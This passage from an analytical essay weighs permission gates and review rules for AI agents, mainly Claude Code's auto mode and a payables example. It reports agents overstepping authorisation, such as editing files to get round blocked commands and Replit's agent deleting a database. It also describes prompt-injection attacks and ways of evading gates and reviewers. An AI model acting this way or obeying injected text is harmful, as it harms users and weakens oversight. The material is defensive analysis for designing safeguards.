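Auto mode is much more likely to allow an action when the user explicitly requests it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, recorded auto mode's verdicts on a set of tool calls that the researchers had prompted through the system message. When they moved the same instructions to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is sensible when the user knows what they are asking for, but it offers little protection when the user is mistaken or when a fraudster has deceived them, as happened to the employee at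 Arup.

Anthropic has since limited what a user can authorise. Under the changes it described in August, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation can add its own absolute bans.

Users can also withdraw permission. If a user tells the agent not to publish any changes, the classifier blocks attempts to publish until the user lifts the ban. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the ban can disappear when the software summarises a long conversation. It recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any restriction that must hold.

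Some permissions depend on company records instead of anything the user said. In Zhao and Lin's test, for example, a notice lowered the supervisor's payment limit. An agent would find that notice through a tool, so it wouldn't reach a classifier that receives no tool results. The payment system would have to look up the current limit itself.

### How well people check commands

Anthropic's strongest argument for auto mode is that people are worse at checking actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

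The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. There were 800 commands that only the classifier blocked and 6 that only the tester blocked. If both had checked every command, and either could block it, they would have caught:

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

A human reviewer who behaved like these testers would therefore add almost nothing to the classifier.

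Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate didn't fall. Anthropic attributes the testers' decline to approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may not have read the prompt, understood the command or cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers, if those who approve quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

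The artificial setting probably makes people look worse than they are. A programmer with years of work on a laptop has more reason to read a deletion command than a tester doing an exercise. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. But only a very large bias could account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The study compares auto mode with the ordinary clicking it replaces, not with the work of a specialist who reviews three database changes a week.

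Approval rates from real use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The tester study avoids this problem because the right response to its planted command was known.

### Harm in flagged sessions

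Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session's severity from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm the user had requested.

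Unrequested harm of severity 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode also had lower rates at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode causes harm more often. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions (invented figures), manual approval would produce about 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode about 7.2, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look better. A model did the grading, so any systematic mistake it made about severity or intent would also affect the results.

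### Tests with hostile text

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer.

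The test shows little about the gate itself, because the models left it almost nothing to stop. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. The Codex results are more informative about gates in general. There, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

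The zero also covers fewer distinct attacks than 720 suggests, because each scenario ran ten times. If 4% of all comparable scenarios could succeed, a random set of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in 20:

$$0.96^{72} \approx 0.05$$

A real attacker can also keep adjusting an attack until it gets past the gate in use, whereas the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

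In a two-week exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier further by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent mistakes, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

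Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to the whole approach when auto mode came out. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argued that a defence built on a language model is inherently unreliable because it may not give the same answer every time. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do.

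After the August results, Willison (2026) softened on one point. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. He was particularly worried that a malicious software package with ordinary-looking setup instructions could lead the agent to run a second malicious package. Outside researchers have since reported failures, including an attack that Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

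In response to the sandbox proposal, Anthropic says that sandboxes take work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes to the files it lets the agent modify. But Willison is right that a hard limit still holds when the classifier makes a mistake. Claude Code lets users run a sandbox and the classifier together, and anyone whose agent handles valuable data has good reason to do so.

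### Independent measurements

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release, using requests deliberately vague about which things to change or how much risk to take. The 128 prompts covered the routine work of running software systems and led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

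Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions skipped the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows automatically. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. As with a change to a supplier's bank details, the risk of such an edit depends on what relies on the file.

The classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, even among the 160 actions that reached it. Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's corresponding rates of 17% and 0.4%, because they chose hard cases while Anthropic sampled employees' work. Their result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is weakest at judging authorisation. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of what each vague request permitted, and Anthropic has changed the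 classifier since.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, tests the kind of hidden harm that worries Willison. The text of a command may not show what it does. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with "make migrate", a command that runs whatever steps a project file lists under "migrate". Those steps also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request exactly.

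They measured how many tasks ended in harm, first on a general set of 682 risky coding tasks and then on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool:

| | General tasks | Harm hidden in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Caper, the researchers' own gate, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files changed and what the command tried to send over the network. Another model then reviews a short report of these effects. If it rejects the command, Caper discards the changes and sends the agent the reason.

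The researchers also made a harmless version of each hidden-harm task, with the same request and command but a safe tool. In a test outside Claude Code, a model that had to predict a command's effects blocked 61.8% of these harmless tasks, while one that received the observed effects blocked 1.0%. The stricter judgement had reduced harm only by blocking much safe work, whereas better information reduced both the harm and the unnecessary blocking.

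These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues used Claude Code's software and rules, but with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The run without approval also used different agent software, so it is only roughly comparable to auto mode. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is cleaner because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models. However, the team built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, and didn't test attackers who try to detect the isolated copy.

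Trying an action in a copy of the system first works only if its effects stay inside the copy. Software can undo a file change, but it can't test a bank transfer by sending the money and then recalling it. A payables firm could still have its system prepare the payment without releasing it, then pass the resulting payee, account and total to the gate for checking.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes

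Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and in the August announcement it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If that review means clicking through another permission prompt, the advice seems at odds with the tester study, in which testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. The difference suggests that users read plans more carefully. It doesn't show that they catch more harm, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

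Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories, describes this sort of division at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. One engineer usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode, but goes back to approving each action when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work on his behalf. Nuro's engineers use settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, rather than leave them to the classifier or a tired reviewer.

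## Rules that use both grades

Nuro's engineers choose safeguards by action, banning the most dangerous commands and approving each comment on colleagues' work. A company that also labels its inputs by source can require more evidence for actions that could do more harm, and count a trusted source as part of that evidence. It can also forbid certain combinations, such as a payment prompted by a stranger's email.

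### More evidence for more serious actions

A payables firm might set these requirements:

| Action | Evidence the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | None |
| Pay a known supplier up to 10,000 | The account matches the register, and the amount matches the purchase order |
| Pay a known supplier more than 10,000 | The same, plus a request from an authenticated manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A call to a phone number the firm already had |

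A stranger's invoice can prompt any of these actions but can't be used as evidence for them. A manager's login supports making a large payment but isn't enough on its own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take.

Shi and colleagues' ratio of trust to risk also requires more trust as the risk rises. But a high enough trust score can satisfy a ratio by itself, whereas a list of requirements doesn't let one kind of evidence replace another. As with endorsement, the evidence has to be independent, so an invoice and a follow-up email from the same address count as one piece of evidence.

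Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out a strict version for high-risk actions. Every required piece of evidence must be valid, and missing, expired or contradictory evidence doesn't count. A root policy lists the basic requirements, and the firm's everyday rules can add to them but not remove any. Each approval covers one exact action and works once, so a fraudster couldn't swap the account number after a manager had approved the payment. In each of 100 trials on a small test version, the team made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one succeeded. The scheme doesn't establish that the evidence is true.

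### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts a combination instead. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

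If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't run by itself. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. The property about inputs is a source grade, while the other two describe how much harm the agent could do.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the private contents of the inbox to the attacker. Developers can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it without private data, or having a person check each message to an untrusted recipient. The payables assistant has all three properties too. It would be useless without the ledger, so the firm would have to restrict it to vetted invoices or have a person approve its payments and outgoing messages.

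An agent can sometimes change its pair of properties partway through a session. For example, it might search the web and then open internal records, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

Willison liked Meta's rule when it appeared. His own warning about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally covered only data theft, whereas Meta's rule also covers damage, such as a changed record. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he supports the rule by citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, repeatedly adjusting their attacks to get past them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. If defences are this unreliable, it makes sense to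 limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". Willison later pointed out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for it would complicate the rule. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

The rule also permits an agent that reads only trusted material to change live systems unsupervised, which is roughly what Replit's agent did when it deleted Lemkin's database. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes. Meta also excludes misinformation in an agent's answers, which it treats as a less serious result of injection. But an assistant that only advises can satisfy the rule and still give a clerk the wrong account number, which could be the most expensive failure in a payables office.

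The rule also restricts legitimate work. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The payment's destination has to come from untrusted data, so the agent can't do the task without an endorsement or a person's approval.

### A score with fixed prohibitions

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend scoring each tool call before it runs. Their proposal, which comes from a review of 89 sources, uses five factors:

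| Factor | What raises the risk |
|---|---|
| Action | Deleting, sending, deploying or transferring instead of reading |
| Resource | Regulated data, live infrastructure or a financial account |
| Context | Untrusted text that influenced the call, or signs of injection |
| Delegation | Gaps in the record of who authorised whom, or expired permission |
| Behaviour | An unusual sequence, volume, destination or argument |

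The action and resource factors grade consequences. Context and delegation mostly grade the source. Unusual behaviour can be a sign of a problem with either the consequences or the source.

Surapani and colleagues keep absolute prohibitions outside the score. An invented example shows why. Suppose the payables firm scores each factor from 0 to 4 and holds any call whose total reaches 10. A clerk asks the assistant to email the payroll file to an outside address. The call gets 3 for sending, 4 for payroll data, 0 for context, 0 for delegation and 1 for an unusual destination. The total is only 8, so the file goes out. A fixed ban on sending personal data outside the firm without explicit approval would stop the call whatever its total. The firm would then use the score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted call needs extra approval or logging.

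The review gives no weights, reports no test of the scorer, and calls calibration the key open question. A firm that adopted the idea would have to choose its own weights and deal with the problems of adding up ordinal scores.

Surapani and colleagues also propose that once an agent has read untrusted content, it needs fresh authorisation for each write or send action in that session. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary information to an outside address. The gate blocks both the salary lookup and the email, because the user asked only for a calendar summary and the request for salary data came from an untrusted source. The user can then approve the action once, narrow it or confirm the block.

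A rule like this works only if the gate has both facts. A gate at the email service receives a valid credential and an outside address but nothing about the invitation, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A gate in the agent's own software has the history, but a second agent might call the email tool by a route that bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

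Memory can weaken the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a single session. An agent can store a stranger's text in one session and treat it as trusted in the next, unless the stored text keeps its untrusted label.

### A day of 1,000 actions

The following example uses invented figures to compare the simplest combined rules. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 900 are minor and 100 are serious. An error loses $10 on a minor action and $20,000 on a serious one. The agent bases 400 of the minor actions and 30 of the serious ones on untrusted input. The error rate is 0.1% for actions based on trusted input and 1% for those based on untrusted input.

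| Kind of action | Number | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, trusted input | 500 | 0.1% | $10 | $5 |
| Minor, untrusted input | 400 | 1% | $10 | $40 |
| Serious, trusted input | 70 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $1,400 |
| Serious, untrusted input | 30 | 1% | $20,000 | $6,000 |

With no review, the firm expects to lose $7,445 a day. Now suppose that a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, leaving a fifth of the expected loss. If the firm reviews only the serious actions, it pays $500 for 100 reviews. It still bears the full $45 from minor actions and a fifth of the $7,400 from serious ones:

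$$500 + 45 + 0.2 \times 7{,}400 = 2{,}025$$

The same steps give the cost of the other rules:

| What the firm reviews | Reviews a day | Remaining loss | Total at $5 a review | Total at $50 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $7,445 | $7,445 | $7,445 |
| Untrusted input | 430 | $2,613 | $4,763 | $24,113 |
| Serious actions | 100 | $1,525 | **$2,025** | $6,525 |
| Actions that are both | 30 | $2,645 | $2,795 | **$4,145** |
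| Actions that are either | 500 | $1,493 | $3,993 | $26,493 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of an "either" rule: an agent asks a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the action would exceed a spending limit. In the table, reviewing actions of either kind leaves the smallest loss, but it's expensive because 400 of the 500 reviews concern actions with only $10 at stake.

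*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises converting such rates into the number of cases people will face. If each review takes five minutes, the "either" rule requires almost 42 hours of reviewing a day. Reviewing only serious actions takes a little over eight hours, and reviewing only actions that meet both conditions takes two and a half.

### The break-even rule

A general rule follows from comparing the cost of one action with and without a review. Let $p$ be the probability of an error, $L$ the loss it would cause, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $r$ the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected cost is $pL$. With one, the firm pays for the review and bears the errors that reviewers miss:

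$$r + (1-c)\,pL$$

The review is worthwhile if this is less than $pL$, which simplifies to:

$$p \times L \times c > r$$

The firm should therefore review an action when the error probability times the loss times the catch rate exceeds the review's cost. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, uses a similar loss-sensitive rule to decide which uncertain readings of invoices and bank statements to send to a person. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard version, which assumes that a review prevents the whole loss. Under that assumption, a review is worthwhile when the error probability exceeds the review's cost divided by the loss.

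Reviewing a serious action saves an expected $160 if the input is untrusted and $16 if it is trusted. For minor actions, the savings are 8 cents and 0.8 cents. If a review costs $5, every serious action is worth reviewing and no minor action is. Once a review costs more than $16, only serious actions on untrusted input are worth reviewing, and above $160 nothing is. A $5 review of a minor action would be worthwhile only if the action were more than 62.5% likely to be wrong.

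Consequence matters more than source in this example because a serious error costs 2,000 times as much as a minor one, while untrusted input makes an error only ten times as likely. Source matters more when all the stakes are similar. If every action could lose $1,000, a review would save $8 on average when the input is untrusted and 80 cents when it is trusted. At $5 a review, the firm should then review only the actions based on untrusted input.

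The formula leaves out the cost of false blocks. If reviewers wrongly hold up 2% of good actions and each delay costs $100, false blocks add about $2 to the cost of each review, or roughly $1,000 a day under the "either" rule.

The simple rule also treats each error as separate, although an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. In the book's example, the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and the model justifies reviewing about a fifth of actions, while the simple rule justifies reviewing none. The minor actions here have an average expected loss of 5 cents, so under the same model a $5 review of any of them would be worth its cost only if leaving them all unreviewed made each at least about 50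 times as harmful.

### When reviewers tire

The calculation assumes reviewers catch the same share of errors whether they handle 30 cases or 500. If they caught only 30% at 500 cases, the "either" rule would cost $7,713 a day, more than having no review. The rule for serious actions is the cheapest with a constant catch rate, but it would cost more than the "both" rule if reviewers caught 80% of errors when handling 30 cases and less than about 70% when handling 100.

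*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this kind of decline with 125 coding-agent actions chosen to include many hard cases. The simulated reviewer was perfect up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of actions for review let through 42% of the dangerous ones.

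Turan assumed the decline instead of measuring it in people, so a firm can't use the simulation to find its own limit. Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence that people catch less after many prompts, although it measured hurried approvals of coding commands. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many of them reviewers catch. It also recommends a limit on cases per reviewer for each risk tier. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers.

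A firm can also use source labels to inform reviewers rather than to choose which actions they review. Surapani and colleagues want approval requests to show the action, its arguments and the sources that influenced it. If the firm reviews every serious action and this information raises the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the daily cost falls from $2,025 to $1,285 with no extra reviews.

### Wrong labels and wrong estimates

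If the firm wrongly labels 10 of the 30 untrusted inputs behind serious actions as trusted, reviewing only serious actions with untrusted inputs misses those ten, and the daily cost of that rule rises from $2,795 to $4,345. Reviewing all serious actions still costs $2,025, because that rule doesn't use the label. At $50 a review, the firm would have to mislabel 22 of the 30 before reviewing all serious actions became cheaper.

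*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, shows how much these labels depend on the people who set up the system. Even if the software that enforces the rules is sound, the application's developers still have to classify each source and describe what each tool does. If an attacker has changed an address in a trusted directory, the gate will approve the wrong recipient even though it applies its rule correctly.

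The error rates may be wrong too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models should hand decisions to people, proves that expected cost rises with the size of a consistent bias in the estimated probabilities. The example with $50 reviews assumes an error rate of 0.1% on trusted input. If the true rate is above 0.31%, the firm should review all serious actions.

A firm can't learn this error rate unless it checks some trusted actions, so it should review a random sample of them. Lonkar shows that finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove the rate is zero. If the firm checks 3,000 actions and finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. A firm with 70 serious actions on trusted input a day would need 43 days to check that many.

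### An attacker who chooses the route

Error rates describe accidents and unsophisticated fraud fairly well, but a determined attacker looks for a route that nobody reviews. If the firm reviews only actions that are both serious and based on untrusted input, the attacker needs to avoid only one of those conditions. For example, a fraudster could take over a clerk's email account and send a request for a large payment, which would then carry a trusted label. Under the "either" rule, the fraudster would also have to keep the payment small to avoid review.

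This could change the firm's choice at $50 a review. Reviewing every serious action costs $2,380 a day more than reviewing only those that are both. But if a fraudster tries to steal $20,000 through a trusted account, the extra reviews save an expected $16,000:

$$0.8 \times 20{,}000 = 16{,}000$$

The wider rule is therefore worth its cost if such attempts occur about once a week. The firm might get most of this protection for less by reviewing payments to new accounts, whatever their source, since a thief has to send the money to a new account.

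Reviewing more actions also makes it easier for an attacker to hide a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In a simulation of this attack by Turan, when the gate sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to succeed 40% of the time. When the gate sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack on automatic checks, in which borderline calls use up the capacity for careful evaluation. Limiting how many requests each outside sender can trigger would help against both attacks.

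### Which rule suits which setting

The rules also differ in how easily an auditor can check a past decision and how much work they take to maintain:

| Rule | Records an auditor needs | Upkeep | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review untrusted input | The label on every input at the time | Source lists, and tracking through summaries | Use a trusted channel |
| Review serious actions | The action and its tier | Tiers, whenever tools change | Split a large theft into small actions |
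| Review actions that are both | Label and tier | Both lists | Defeat either condition |
| Review actions that are either | Label and tier | Both lists | Defeat both conditions, or flood the reviewers |
| Weighted score | Every factor, and the weights in force | Both lists, plus recalibration | Keep the total just below the threshold |
| Rule of Two | The agent's inputs, access and tools | A new check whenever any of these changes | Use a trusted channel, or text stored in memory |

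**Reviewing serious actions** suits the payables office because it makes few large payments, reviews cost little compared with the possible loss, and an auditor can usually tell from the payment record whether the rule applied. The firm still needs limits on daily totals to catch a theft split into small payments.

**Reviewing only actions that are both high-risk and requested by an untrusted source** makes sense when review requires an expensive specialist, such as a senior engineer or a lawyer. The firm needs good labels and strong authentication, because no human will review serious requests from trusted people. The rule is a poor choice where staff accounts are easy to steal.

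**Reviewing untrusted input** fits an assistant whose actions all have similar stakes, such as one that sorts messages from the public into queues.

The "either" rule suits automatic checks better than human review. Suppose a software check costs 2 cents and catches half of all errors. On average, it prevents 5 cents in losses on a minor action with untrusted input but only half a cent on one with trusted input, so the firm should run it on everything except minor actions with trusted input. People can then review the serious actions that remain. The firm can apply the break-even rule separately to each kind of check, using the error rate left after any earlier checks.

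**A weighted score** is worth the effort for a large organisation with many kinds of action and enough records of past errors to set the weights. Without those records, the weights are guesses, and staff will find it hard to explain why one payment scored 9 and another 10.

**The Rule of Two** is most useful while developers are designing an agent and have no error rates to put into a formula. It suits public-facing agents, because attackers can keep trying until something works. For example, a travel assistant can search the web and use a customer's details as long as the customer confirms each booking. If people can't realistically confirm every action, the developers have to remove one of the three properties.
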